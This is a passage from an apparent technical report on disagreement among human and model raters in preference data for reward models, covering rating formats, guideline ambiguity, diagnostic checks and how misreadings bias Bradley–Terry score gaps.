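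With identical definitions, one layout produced a quarter more hate speech labels than another. The models' accuracy varied much less, by at most three percentage points. Raters applied both labels least often when both questions were on one screen. Some may have ticked one box and moved on, whereas a separate screen for each question made them consider both. Kern and colleagues suspect that the one-screen layout is the most common in practice because it takes the fewest clicks.

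The order of the questions mattered too. Raters who went through all their tweets twice found less offensive language when they were asked about it on the second pass, perhaps because they were tired by then. In an earlier experiment that Kern and colleagues describe, raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when that question came first and 39.3% when it came second.

Kern and colleagues also compared the majority label for each tweet across layouts, using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For offensive language, labels from the single-screen layout agreed with those from the other four at 0.63 to 0.66, while the other four agreed with each other at 0.70 to 0.74. Different people labelled under each layout, so some disagreement would have appeared even if the screens had been identical. The size of this effect is unknown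 because no two groups used the same layout.

The trained models help separate the effect of layout from differences between individual raters. The models from the four multi-screen layouts agreed with each other at 0.86 to 0.90 in their predictions about offensive language, but with the single-screen model at only 0.68 to 0.75. Training therefore seems to have smoothed out many of the differences between raters but kept the difference between layouts, as one would expect if raters' quirks acted mostly as noise and the single screen introduced a bias.

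These raters judged single tweets rather than choosing between two responses, so the percentages should not be applied to preference data. The results still give developers a reason to test their rating screens as well as their definitions. For example, NVIDIA's raters might have given different labels if their screen had asked for the overall choice first.

### Scoring responses and choosing between them

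Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, studied rating format using real preference data. They took 720 items from Anthropic's 2022 dataset, each with a conversation and two possible responses, and had 33 computer science students judge them in two formats. In one, the students scored each response separately from 1 to 5. In the other, they saw both responses and either chose one, marking it as a little better or much better, or chose neither. For each item, the same two students gave judgments in both formats, at different times and in a different order.

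The researchers asked the students to judge "quality", which they deliberately left undefined to allow for personal interpretations. A one-hour training session included examples about helpfulness, harmlessness and invented facts, but no rule for weighing them against each other. The study varied the format and, in a later part, the raters, but kept the same vague wording throughout.

Dsouza and Kovatchev found that students agreed only slightly more when they compared two responses directly than when they scored each one separately. Developers often prefer pairwise choices because they expect people to agree more about which response is better than about what score to give. When students compared responses directly, two students preferred the same response, or both had no preference, on 59% of items. When the researchers inferred each student's preference from the separate scores, the figure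 was 54%. Agreement corrected for chance, measured by kappa, was 0.40 for direct comparisons and 0.38 for separate scores, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The students' own answers also changed between formats. A student's direct choice matched the preference implied by their scores on 60% of items, with a kappa of 0.50. Mismatches between one person's answers in the two formats were therefore nearly as common as mismatches between two people using the same format. Some of this is ordinary inconsistency, since people also changed their minds in the three-day repeat test described earlier, where the format stayed the same. No group of students repeated the same format, so how much of their inconsistency came from the switch is unknown.

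Raters also found different items difficult in the two formats. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if its two raters were at least three points apart. About 10% of the separately scored responses and 13% of the direct comparisons were ambiguous. The overlap between the two sets was 0.25, on a scale from 0 (no shared items) to 1 (identical sets). If the sets were unrelated, the overlap would be roughly 0.11 to 0.16.

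Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that ambiguity depends more on the task's design than on the items. That may be too strong. Each item had two raters, so one careless answer could put an item in the ambiguous set or keep it out, and the sets might have differed a good deal even if the students had used the same format twice. The low overlap still matters to anyone who looks for unclear passages in a guideline by reading the items raters disagreed about, because a different format would have led them to read mostly different items.

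Removing the ambiguous items raised agreement on the direct choices from 0.40 to 0.64, and the researchers describe the remaining data as high quality. The filter was bound to raise agreement somewhat, since it removes items because their raters disagreed. It may also remove the pairs on which different readings of "quality" lead to different choices.

### What written principles leave to the rater

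Replacing a word such as "quality" with a list of principles gives raters more to go on, but they still have decisions to make. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, sort pairs of responses into three cases according to what the principles imply:

- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: at least one principle favours each response.
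- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

Suppose a guideline contains the principles "answer the question" and "don't give medical advice without the facts it depends on". The fever medicine pair is then a case of conflict, because the first principle favours the single dose and the second favours asking for the child's weight. If the guideline contained only "don't be rude" and "don't reveal private information", the same pair would be a case of indifference.

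Buyl and colleagues use "discretion" for the freedom raters have to decide which response is better. When the principles agree on the better response (consensus), raters need no discretion. When the principles disagree (conflict), raters have to decide which principle should take priority. When the principles favor neither response (indifference), raters can choose either one for any reason, and the principles can't explain the choice.

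To see how often each case arises, the researchers applied 21 principles from a separate project to the harm-avoidance part of Anthropic's 2022 data and to PKU-SafeRLHF, a public dataset of safety preferences. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge which response, if any, each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in about 15–20% of pairs. In the rest, they either agreed or none of them favoured either response.

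The researchers then measured how raters used their discretion. Their first measure, arbitrariness, is the share of consensus pairs on which a rater chose the response that went against the principles. The second compares how raters rank the principles. When two principles conflict, each choice counts as a win for the principle it agrees with. The researchers fit a weight for each principle to these wins, using the Bradley–Terry formula with principles in place of responses.

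Sorting the weights gives each rater's ranking of the principles. The discrepancy between two raters is the percentage of pairs they rank in opposite order. It is 0% for identical rankings, 100% for reversed ones and about 50% for unrelated ones. The table compares each rater's ranking with the ranking implied by the original human labels.

| Rater | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, PKU data | Discrepancy, Anthropic data | Discrepancy, PKU data |
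|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward model trained on their labels (Llama-3 8B) | 21.8% | 13.6% | 14.3% | 15.9% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |
| GPT-4o | Under 1% | Under 1% | 35.1% | 25.1% |

The human arbitrariness figures are not error rates. The 21 principles did not come from either dataset's guidelines, so a label that goes against them may have been correct under the instructions the rater had. GPT-4o may also have misjudged which response better fit a principle. Its near-perfect score only shows that its choices matched its earlier judgements.

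When principles conflicted in Anthropic's harm-avoidance data, the human labels most often matched the principles of rejecting conspiracy theories, avoiding racism and sexism, and rejecting cruelty, though no principle prevailed every time. Helpfulness and obedience ranked near the bottom, as one would expect in data collected to reduce harm.

Buyl and colleagues set out to compare raters, but the PKU data also shows the effect of changing what raters judge, because it labels which response was more helpful and which was safer separately from overall preference. The ranking of priorities implied by the overall preferences differed by 25.6% from the one implied by the helpfulness labels and by 32.1% from the one implied by the safety labels. Changing the criterion altered the apparent priorities about as much as replacing the human raters with GPT-4o. Helpfulness and safety are explicitly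 different criteria, so this doesn't measure the effect of two readings of one word. But a rater who takes "better" to mean "safer" is in effect applying a different criterion from one who takes it to mean "more helpful".

Guideline writers can try to reduce discretion by changing the list of principles, but Buyl and colleagues point out that reducing conflict tends to increase indifference, and vice versa. Adding principles leaves fewer pairs that no principle covers, but creates more chances for conflict. Removing contested principles, or making them more specific, reduces conflict but leaves more pairs uncovered. In the fever example, a writer could replace a general principle about missing facts with the narrower rule "ask for a child's weight before giving a dose". This rule would conflict with other principles less often, but it wouldn't cover an adult who asks about a medicine without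 mentioning that they are pregnant.

### Replacing human raters with models

A developer could try to avoid these disagreements by having a language model give the labels. Dsouza and Kovatchev's results seem at first to support this. Most pairs of models they tested agreed with a kappa above 0.8, about twice the kappa among the students in their study on which response was better.

However, those labels didn't depend on any instructions. The researchers calculated how predictable the two responses were to each model and counted the more predictable one as its preference. The models may have agreed because they learned similar patterns of language, and several pairings compared a model with a further-trained version of itself, so the agreement doesn't show that they shared an understanding of "quality". When the researchers asked four models to judge quality, the smallest model's labels had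 no correlation with the human ones, and the other three models' labels had correlations of only 0.2 to 0.25. These models had at most 8 billion parameters and were far weaker than current ones, whose labels may correlate more strongly with human labels.

Models and people also found different items ambiguous, with an overlap below 0.07 when the models' labels came from predictability. A developer who used disagreement between these models to choose items for human review would have missed most of the items that people disagreed on.

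The larger models that Buyl and colleagues tested had more consistent priorities, but these differed from the human raters' priorities. On the Anthropic data, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generally placed supporting democracy, respecting human rights and respecting non-Western views near the top. A developer who used one of these models as the only rater would get labels that followed its ranking, even if no one at the company had chosen it. Without a second rater who might disagree, the developer couldn't tell from the labels that the principles allowed more than one choice.

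Newer models given a much longer guideline still disagreed about what it required. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three models the complete OpenAI model specification, a public document on how the company's models should behave. The models were Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded. Each judged whether the same 5,000 responses from OpenAI models complied with the specification, so only the rater varied.

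Claude 4 Sonnet marked 48.1% of the responses as either breaking the specification or unclear, compared with 35.5% for o3 and 36.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Pairs of models gave the same verdict 67.5% to 76.8% of the time, whereas random verdicts at those rates would match a little over half the time. Chance-corrected agreement among all three was 0.42, close to the students' agreement in Dsouza and Kovatchev's study, although the tasks are too different for a direct comparison.

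Zhang and colleagues wrote the requests to force a choice between two values, so agreement would probably be higher on ordinary requests. In one, a user asks for a paragraph without caveats promising a company's board that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. The researchers examined the disagreements and concluded that most came from different interpretations of the specification, not from oversights.

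In one example, a parent asks for a home-school science curriculum that leaves out evolution and climate change. The response supplies one that contains nothing false, so o3 judged that it complied with the specification. Claude 4 Sonnet judged that it did not, because leaving out well-established theories went against the specification's emphasis on factual accuracy. Both readings are reasonable, and it is unclear from the word "accuracy" whether an omission counts as inaccurate.

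The models weren't consistently strict or lenient either. In another example, where a response explains in general terms how banks assess loans, this time Claude 4 Sonnet accepted it as educational, while o3 rejected it for giving financial advice without a disclaimer. A developer therefore couldn't correct for the differences by making all of one model's verdicts slightly harsher.

The examples also include the cases that Buyl and colleagues call conflict and indifference. Some requests could be either dangerous or part of legitimate research, so the instruction to assume good intentions favoured answering while the safety rules favoured refusing. In a case of indifference, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon from household items. Every OpenAI model refused, but only some suggested safer ways to protect oneself. All the responses passed the compliance check, so it gave no basis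 for preferring the more useful refusals.

Using models as raters doesn't remove the ambiguity in a guideline. A single model applies one interpretation, often without anyone noticing, and several models may apply different ones. Guideline writers can use these disagreements to find passages to reconsider. The disagreements are weaker evidence of how people would read those passages, because models and people can have trouble with different items.

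Models judge responses better when people have already settled the ambiguous points. Mu and colleagues broke OpenAI's safety policy into simple statements, such as "Response contains a short apology", and had models judge whether each was true of a response. They contrast this with instructions such as "choose the response that is less harmful", which leave the model to decide what counts as harm. On 518 responses that the researchers had labelled, the largest model was right 93.6% of the time and the smallest 43.8%. They didn't test the same models on both kinds of instruction, so these figures don't measure how much the simpler statements helped.

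### When more than one answer is reasonable

Most of these studies made raters choose one answer even when they could see a case for another. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) examine the "rating indeterminacy" this hides, which occurs when the criteria allow several interpretations, so that one rater may consider more than one answer correct.

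Suppose ten raters judge the fever medicine pair and six choose the single dose. Those six may be sure that "helpful" means answering at once, while the other four are sure it means asking for the weight. Or all ten may think both responses are defensible, and six happened to click the single dose. The labels are identical, although the guideline divided the raters in the first case and left them all undecided in the second. An earlier version of the work, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, proves that forced choices can't distinguish such cases, even if raters never make mistakes, unless the options cover every view a rater might hold, for example by including "both are reasonable".

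A developer who replaces human raters with a model usually picks the model that agrees with them most often. But people and models may choose differently when they are unsure. For example, people unsure whether a comment is toxic might tend to call it harmless, while a model tends to call it toxic. Agreement on forced choices would then partly measure this difference rather than whether people and the model consider the same answers reasonable.

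The earlier version tests this with five models and a dataset of online comments in which one option combined "not toxic" with "hard to say". Nobody knew how many people who chose that option would also have accepted "toxic", so the researchers tried several possible percentages. If none of them would have accepted "toxic", the model that agreed most with the human labels was also the best at deciding which comments to filter out. If 30% would have, that model matched the decisions based on human judgements for only 55% of comments, compared with 84% for the best model.

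In the published version, Guerdan and colleagues extended the comparison to 11 rating tasks and nine commercial models. When they chose a model by its agreement with raters' forced choices, it performed up to 31% worse than the model they would have chosen if raters had marked every answer they considered reasonable.

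## Telling unclear instructions apart from other causes of disagreement

A labelled dataset shows how often raters disagreed, but not why. The instructions may have been unclear, or some pairs may be hard to judge. Raters may also have been careless, lacked a settled preference, or differed in their tastes and values. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) lists unclear guidelines, ambiguous text and differing perspectives among the competing explanations, and *Counting on Consensus* (2026) warns against treating low agreement as proof of poor data.

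The cause of a disagreement matters because the remedy for one cause can do harm when applied to another. Rewriting a guideline to remove a difference in values may suppress opinions worth collecting, and a developer who mistakes a misreading for a difference in values will train the misreading into the model.

### The pattern each cause leaves

The most useful things to know are whether raters agree with themselves and whether they agree with each other.

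| Cause | Pattern in the labels | Check that shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | A rater contradicts themselves even on easy pairs, or favours one side of the screen | Repeated pairs, some with the order swapped |
| Hard items | Many raters split on the same pairs and change their minds about them | Several raters per pair, with some repeats |
| Absent or unstable preferences | A rater is steady on easy pairs, but on others changes their answer over time or with the wording | Repeated and reworded items |
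| Different tastes or values | Each rater is consistent, but raters differ even when they agree on what the criterion means | Written reasons, then two versions of the guideline |
| Different readings of the guideline | Each rater is consistent, but raters differ on pairs where the readings favour different responses | Written reasons, then two versions of the guideline |
| One misreading that everyone shares | Raters agree | Two versions of the guideline |

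Differences in annotators' values and differences in how they read the guidelines produce nearly the same pattern of disagreement, so repeating items can't distinguish between them. Causes can also combine. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that people from different groups may interpret the same ambiguous text in systematically different ways.

### A procedure for checking a dataset

Most of these checks need new labels, but a sample of a few hundred pairs may be enough. If the original raters have left, new raters can show how people read the guideline, though not how the original raters read it.

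1. **Recover the individual labels.** Majority votes hide the evidence. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, had to get individual labels from the creators of two datasets. The public version of one, NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, had left out the pairs with the most disagreement.
2. **Repeat some pairs.** In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of 10,000 items costs $250. They also recommend 15–20 repeats per rater, which is harder. HelpSteer2's raters labelled about 75 pairs each, so 5% would be only four repeats, enough to assess the whole group but not any one person.
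3. **Swap the order in some repeats.** A rater who picks the left-hand response both times has chosen a position, not a response. Failures on easy pairs suggest carelessness. Skimming is a weaker sign, since *Tracing How Annotators Think* tracked raters' mouse movements and found no link between reading less of a response and disagreeing more.
4. **Reword some items without changing their meaning.** Ghafouri and colleagues treat "harmful" and "dangerous" as equivalent in one of their examples. In a test of a guideline, that swap could itself change the reading, so a changed answer wouldn't prove that the preference was unstable.
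5. **Have several raters judge the same pairs.** Group the disagreements by type, such as pairs with a clarifying question or a hedge. A faulty passage should cause most trouble on the pairs it governs. Keep the original format, because Dsouza and Kovatchev found that raters disagreed about different items when the format changed.
6. **Ask for written reasons.** "What did you take 'helpful' to mean here?" is more useful than "Why did you choose this?"
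7. **Randomly assign raters to two versions of the guideline.** One group gets the original and the other gets a version that defines the doubtful term. Both label the same pairs.

The last check is the strongest because only the wording differs between the groups. Suppose 85% of raters choose the single dose in the fever medicine pair when the guideline says "choose the more helpful response", but only 35% do when it adds that "helpful" means "likely to lead to a good outcome for the user". Raters using the original guideline mostly agree with each other, so measuring their agreement would not reveal that the wording was unclear.

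The new wording should explain the question without telling raters which response to prefer. If it were "prefer responses that ask for missing facts", the labels would probably shift even if every rater had understood "helpful" as intended and liked direct answers.

The comparison also needs enough raters. Suppose 20 people use each version and each person labels 50 relevant pairs. If the correlation between one rater's labels (the ρ in the earlier formula for repeated labelling) is 0.1, each group's 1,000 labels are as informative as about 170 independent ones. The margin of error for the difference between the groups is then about 11 percentage points, so a 5-point shift would be easy to miss, though a 50-point shift would be obvious.

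### Where a misread guideline appears in a variance model

Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, propose a statistical model that divides labelling errors by source. It describes how likely rater i is to label item j correctly on occasion t:

tendency to be correct = μ_j + β_j + ρ_i + σ_ijt

- μ_j stands for the item's true label.
- β_j is the item's difficulty, which affects every rater.
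- ρ_i is a rater's stable tendency across items, such as making mistakes for lack of medical knowledge. It has a separate value for each rater, unlike the single ρ used above.
- σ_ijt is whatever changes from one occasion to the next, such as tiredness.

A logistic function then turns the total into a probability, as in the Bradley–Terry formula.

This version assumes each item has one right answer. For tasks where people can reasonably disagree, Chew and colleagues replace μ_j with μ_j + δ_ij, where δ_ij is the gap between the shared answer and the answer rater i sincerely believes is right. An error is then a label the rater wouldn't endorse.

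They tried the model on 500 pairs of sentences. Four people judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither, and explained their choices. Two months later, the same four judged whether each label and explanation made sense, without being told whose it was. The table gives the standard deviation for each source, on the model's log-odds scale. A larger number means the source made more difference.

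| Outcome studied | Items | Labellers | Judges | Particular labeller–judge pairings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The label differs from the consensus | 0.74 | 0.30 | – | – |
| The labeller later rejects their own explanation | 0.05 | 1.19 | – | – |
| A judge accepts or rejects a label and explanation | 0.97 | 0.13 | 1.08 | 0.48 |

Errors depended mostly on the item when they were measured against the consensus. The odds of an error were nine times as high on ambiguous items, though this is partly circular because the researchers identified ambiguous items from the same four people's judgements. Errors depended heavily on the person and hardly at all on the item when they were measured against people's own later views. Chew and colleagues conclude that the task is better described as having several consistent interpretations than as having one true answer with errors around it.

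The evidence for that conclusion is weak. A sample of four people gives only a rough estimate of how much people vary, and the 16 pairings include each person judging their own work, which may explain some of the 0.48. The study also found a small effect of occasion (0.22), but its two "occasions" were two ways of scoring the same label rather than two sittings.

The model has no term for the guideline, so the effect of a misreading has to appear in one of its other terms. A rater with a peculiar reading will repeatedly depart from the consensus, and ρ_i will make them look like a poor rater. If the raters split into two camps, the difference will appear in δ_ij, and people in the same camp will tend to approve each other's labels. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that people who learned from the same guidelines could produce this pattern without sharing any deeper point of view.

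If a passage in the guideline confuses everyone, the items it covers will look difficult and have a higher β_j, even though they might be easy under a clearer rule. If everyone misreads the guideline in the same way, the model has no disagreement to divide among causes. The researchers take the true label from the consensus, so they treat the misreading as correct.

To apply the model to preference pairs, an analyst has to change it to estimate how much weight each rater gives to a feature, such as whether a response asks a question. A rater who takes "helpful" to mean "answers at once" will favour direct answers, but won't favour response A overall, because which response is called A is usually arbitrary.

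### What consistency checks can and can't find

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should find out whether labels reflect preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They sort responses into four types:

- **Non-attitudes:** the rater has no preference and answers only because someone asked.
- **Constructed preferences:** the rater forms a preference on the spot from whatever stands out, so it may change with the wording.
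- **Measurement artifacts:** the answer reflects a problem with the task, such as confusion or inattention.
- **Genuine preferences:** the answer reflects the rater's tastes or values, even if these are not fully settled.

The researchers looked for inconsistency in two public datasets. In PRISM, people rated models' replies in their own conversations. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful prompts were. When the same person rated two very similar items, the researchers called the ratings inconsistent if they differed by at least 15 points on a scale of about 100. Ratings were inconsistent in 136 of 683 comparisons in PRISM (20%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (36%).

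Both figures depend heavily on what counts as similar. In an appendix that uses a much wider pool of PRISM comparisons, the rate is about 55%. The PluriHarms comparisons come from only seven pairs of prompts, and the researchers expected four of those pairs to receive different ratings. One of the four paired a question about how a school records grades with one about pupils' personal details. Many of the 240 "inconsistencies" may therefore have been sensible distinctions.

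The three pairs they considered equivalent are better evidence. Ratings differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of 281 comparisons. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

The researchers examined 44 cases in PRISM where someone had given identical replies different ratings. One person rated the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified 25 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference. These shares don't show how common each type is among all labels, because the researchers examined only inconsistent cases. They also relied on their own judgement of whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content.

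For each rater, the researchers compared how much ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random sets of prompts. They then split the raters at the median for consistency. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average. Removing the less consistent half reversed the majority verdict on whether a prompt was harmful for 18.6% of prompts.

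To test the effect on verdicts, they repeatedly drew five raters per prompt. Drawing only from the more consistent half changed 17 verdicts compared with drawing from everyone, and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. They don't explain how these counts produce 18.6%, or report how many verdicts would change if they drew from a random half of the raters. They also didn't test whether the filtering improves a reward model.

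The consistency measure may also favour one reading of "harmful". PluriHarms asks raters whether a helpful answer to the prompt would cause harm in the real world. A rater who instead judges whether the subject is unpleasant could rate every prompt about self-harm similarly high, and so look more consistent than a rater who separates dangerous requests from protective ones. If that happened, filtering by consistency would keep labels based on the misreading and discard some of the careful ones.

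Ghafouri and colleagues recognise that raters can pass every test of consistency while answering different questions. One rater may take "helpful" to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and a third actionable. To find such differences, the researchers suggest cognitive interviews and a statistical test called differential item functioning.

### Differential item functioning

The test comes from psychology and education. Suppose students at two schools have the same overall score in mathematics, but those at one school do much worse on a question about cricket averages. The question probably measures knowledge of cricket as well as mathematics. An item functions differently when people from different groups answer it differently even though they match on the quality being measured.

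To use the test on preference labels, an analyst needs groups of raters and a way to match them. In this invented example, two companies supply 100 raters each. The analyst matches raters across the companies by their scores on 20 clear pairs, where one response is plainly better under any reading of the guidelines. The analyst then compares the matched raters' choices on the fever medicine pair.

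| Correct on the 20 clear pairs | Company 1: chose the clarifying question | Company 2: chose the clarifying question |
|---|---|---|
| 14–17 | 12 of 40 (30%) | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| 18–20 | 21 of 60 (35%) | 39 of 60 (65%) |

At both levels of accuracy, the odds of choosing the clarifying question are about 3.5 times as high at Company 2 as at Company 1, so differences in general carelessness are unlikely to explain the gap. If the companies also differ on other pairs with clarifying questions, but not on pairs about arithmetic or spelling, the analyst should check how each company explained the guideline's treatment of questions.

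The test doesn't show whether Company 2's raters understood "helpful" differently or just liked being asked questions. It also depends on choosing the right groups. If each company's raters are split evenly between the two interpretations, the companies' averages will match and the test won't detect the difference in interpretation.

An analyst could avoid this by grouping raters by how they interpreted the instructions. After labelling, each rater would answer a multiple-choice question about what they took "helpful" to cover, as researchers asked survey respondents what they had counted as smoking. But this won't expose a misreading that all the raters share, because there would be no second group to compare them with.

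### Inferring the cause from responses and reasons

An analyst can try to work out why raters disagreed by reading the disputed responses, as Zhang, Wang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, two public preference datasets. Raters disagreed about which response was better on 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs and 39% of MultiPref pairs, excluding pairs on which nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers sorted a sample of the disagreements by hand into ten causes, and a pair could have more than one.

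| Apparent cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
| Refusal for lack of ability | 4% | 4% |
| One response complies and the other refuses | 5% | 4% |
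| Two different refusals | 20% | 0% |

"Diverging Preferences: When Do Annotators Disagree and Do Models Know?" (first released in 2024) sorts disagreements between raters into ten causes and concludes that most came from individual preferences, not raters' mistakes. None of the ten causes is an unclear guideline, as "task underspecification" refers to the user's prompt. Two raters who disagree about a long answer may like different lengths, or they may disagree about whether "overall helpfulness" includes brevity. The responses look the same either way, so the paper is good evidence about which features raters disagree over, but weaker evidence about why.

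*Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) compared what people say they value with what they reward. It used PRISM, whose participants rated the importance of qualities such as being factual, safe or helpful before they chatted with any models. The researchers analysed 1,396 participants' ratings of 29,347 responses and compared responses to the same prompt.

Responses scored 5.6 points higher for each standard deviation increase in length. Lists and headings added 1.9 points per standard deviation, while refusals and disclaimers subtracted 2.1. The survey included no questions about any of these features.

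Whether participants' ratings matched their stated priorities depended on how the researchers measured each quality. Some measures were based on the text, such as the density of numbers and names as a rough measure of factuality. On average, participants who cared more about a quality gave hardly any more weight to these text measures. However, they gave relatively higher ratings to models that other participants considered strong on that quality. If an analyst finds no link between a criterion and a text measure, the cause may therefore be a poor measure rather than raters misreading the criterion.

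The study also suggests asking for concrete reasons. Participants' reasons for choosing a response closely matched their impressions of it but had little relation to its measured features. "It was more helpful" describes an impression without explaining what created it. Concrete comments were more informative. For example, people who had asked for shorter answers in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones.

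Chen and colleagues found lasting differences between participants' preferences, especially over length, but they couldn't reliably estimate an individual's preferences from a median of six conversations per person. Estimates from two halves of the same person's conversations correlated at only about 0.02. An analyst would likewise need many labels from each rater to detect that rater's own interpretation of the guidelines.

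### When disagreement is legitimate

Some disagreement belongs in the data. If people hold different but defensible views, a majority vote presents one of them as the correct answer, and a model trained on the result gives that answer to everyone. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the date of Malaysia's independence as an example. Malaya became independent in 1957, but Malaysia, which also included Sabah and Sarawak, was formed in 1963, so both dates can be reasonable answers.

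In one study, 20 Malaysians judged responses to 107 prompts about local life. For each prompt, three people judged whether each of three responses was acceptable and explained why. For 79% of prompts, a majority accepted at least two of the responses. That figure is weaker evidence of legitimate disagreement than it seems, because participants accepted 65% of all responses, and accepting responses at random at that rate would produce the same result for about 80% of prompts. The written reasons are better evidence, because some gave coherent local or cultural grounds for accepting responses that a single-winner vote would discard.

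*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger case. The researchers calibrated three psychiatrists on a shared rubric, then had them score 360 AI responses about mental health. Agreement ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.40 is a common minimum, and was lowest for suicide and self-harm. In interviews, the psychiatrists explained their scores through different but coherent approaches. One put safety first, another gave priority to keeping the person engaged, and the third emphasised cultural context.

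Jafari and colleagues conclude that better measurement would not resolve the disagreement. Their results make carelessness and lack of expertise unlikely explanations, but a shared rubric can still leave a choice open. If it doesn't specify how much risk is acceptable to keep a suicidal person talking, each psychiatrist has to decide. A rubric that set this limit might have produced more agreement, even among psychiatrists who thought the limit was wrong.

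Three tests can help distinguish unclear wording from different values as the cause of disagreement. One is to define the unclear term. If wording is the problem, raters should then agree more on the affected pairs, even when the definition doesn't favour either response, whereas raters with different values should still disagree.

A second test is to show raters the intended reading of the guideline alongside their earlier labels. Those who misread it should want to change their labels, while those with different values should want to keep them.

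The third test is to change the criterion. An annotator who values caution will probably favour cautious responses whether the guideline says "helpful", "better" or "more useful to a parent", but one who only took "helpful" to mean "answers at once" should choose differently when that word is replaced.

The results may be mixed, because raters often use their values to fill gaps in a guideline. The developer then has to decide who should settle the open question. In Coyne's terms, raters who are meant to extend the developer's judgement need a rule. If raters have authority of their own, the developer should keep their individual labels and record how each rater understood the question.

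## Working out whether different readings add noise or bias to a reward model

A developer can estimate how a misread guideline affects a reward model from how many raters misread it and how often raters with each reading choose each response. The Bradley–Terry formula converts these figures into a score gap. If a share p of raters choose response B over response A, the best-fitting score gap in B's favor is ln(p / (1 − p)), where ln is the natural logarithm.

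In the fever medicine example, suppose the intended reading of "helpful" is "likely to get the child the right dose". Raters who apply this reading choose B, which asks for the child's weight, 80% of the time and A, which gives a single dose, 20%. B's lead is ln(0.8 / 0.2) = 1.39. These invented percentages describe many pairs of the same kind, since most projects collect only a few labels per pair.

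### Random mistakes shrink the gap

Now suppose that 20% of the labels flip at random because raters misclick or lose concentration. B keeps 80% of the labels meant for it and gains 20% of those meant for A:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

B's lead falls from 1.39 to ln(0.68 / 0.32) = 0.75, but B still wins, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. Collecting more labels makes it more certain that B will win. With 11 labels, A would win a majority by luck about 10% of the time, and with 101 labels, less than 0.1% of the time.

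Random flips average out in the sense that the better response comes out ahead, but its lead stays at 0.75, below the original gap, however large the dataset. Flips also shrink strong preferences more than weak ones. They cut the lead from 4.60 to 1.35 for a response that raters would otherwise choose 99% of the time, and from 0.49 to 0.29 for one they would choose 62% of the time. As a result, a serious error that once outweighed nine small advantages in style now outweighs only four. A developer who knows the flip rate can recover the original preference rate: (0.68 − 0.2) / (1 − 2 × 0.2) = 0.8.

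### A common misreading can reverse it

Suppose instead that nobody misclicks, but 60% of raters read "helpful" as "answers now" and choose A 90% of the time. The other 40% hold the intended reading and choose A 20% of the time. The pooled share for A is:

0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.62

A's lead is now +0.49, but it would be −1.39 under the intended reading. The reward model will score the single dose higher, even though every rater carefully applied a reasonable reading.

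Collecting more labels only narrows the range around this wrong value. The 95% range for A's share is about 52% to 72% with 100 independent labels and 61% to 63% with 10,000.

A minority of raters can reverse the result by misreading the guideline. If m is the share who misread it, raters overall choose A half the time when 0.9m + 0.2(1 − m) = 0.5, so m is about 43%. This is below half because raters who misread the guideline choose A 90% of the time, while the others reject it only 80% of the time. If those who misread it chose A only 60% of the time, they would have to make up 75% of raters to produce a tie.

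Below the turning point, a misreading can look like noise. If 30% of raters misread the guideline, A's share is 41%, the same as if 35% of labels were flipped at random. The two differ on other pairs, because random flips also affect comparisons that the misreading doesn't, such as which of two sums is correct.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, apply the same pooling formula to raters whose judgement shifts under stress. Their paper presents a hypothesis and no new data, but the algebra still works if readings replace mental states. They point out that differences between raters, even those who work independently, average out only if they are centred on the target preference.

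### Why agreement is a poor guide

Two raters agree if both choose A or both choose B, which happens with probability p² + (1 − p)². The table shows this probability for four versions of the example.

| What raters do | Choose A | A's lead | Two raters agree | Majority of three chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All apply the intended reading | 20% | −1.39 | 68% | 10% |
| The same, with 20% random flips | 32% | −0.75 | 56% | 24% |
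| 60% misread "helpful" | 62% | +0.49 | 53% | 68% |
| All misread "helpful" | 90% | +2.20 | 82% | 97% |

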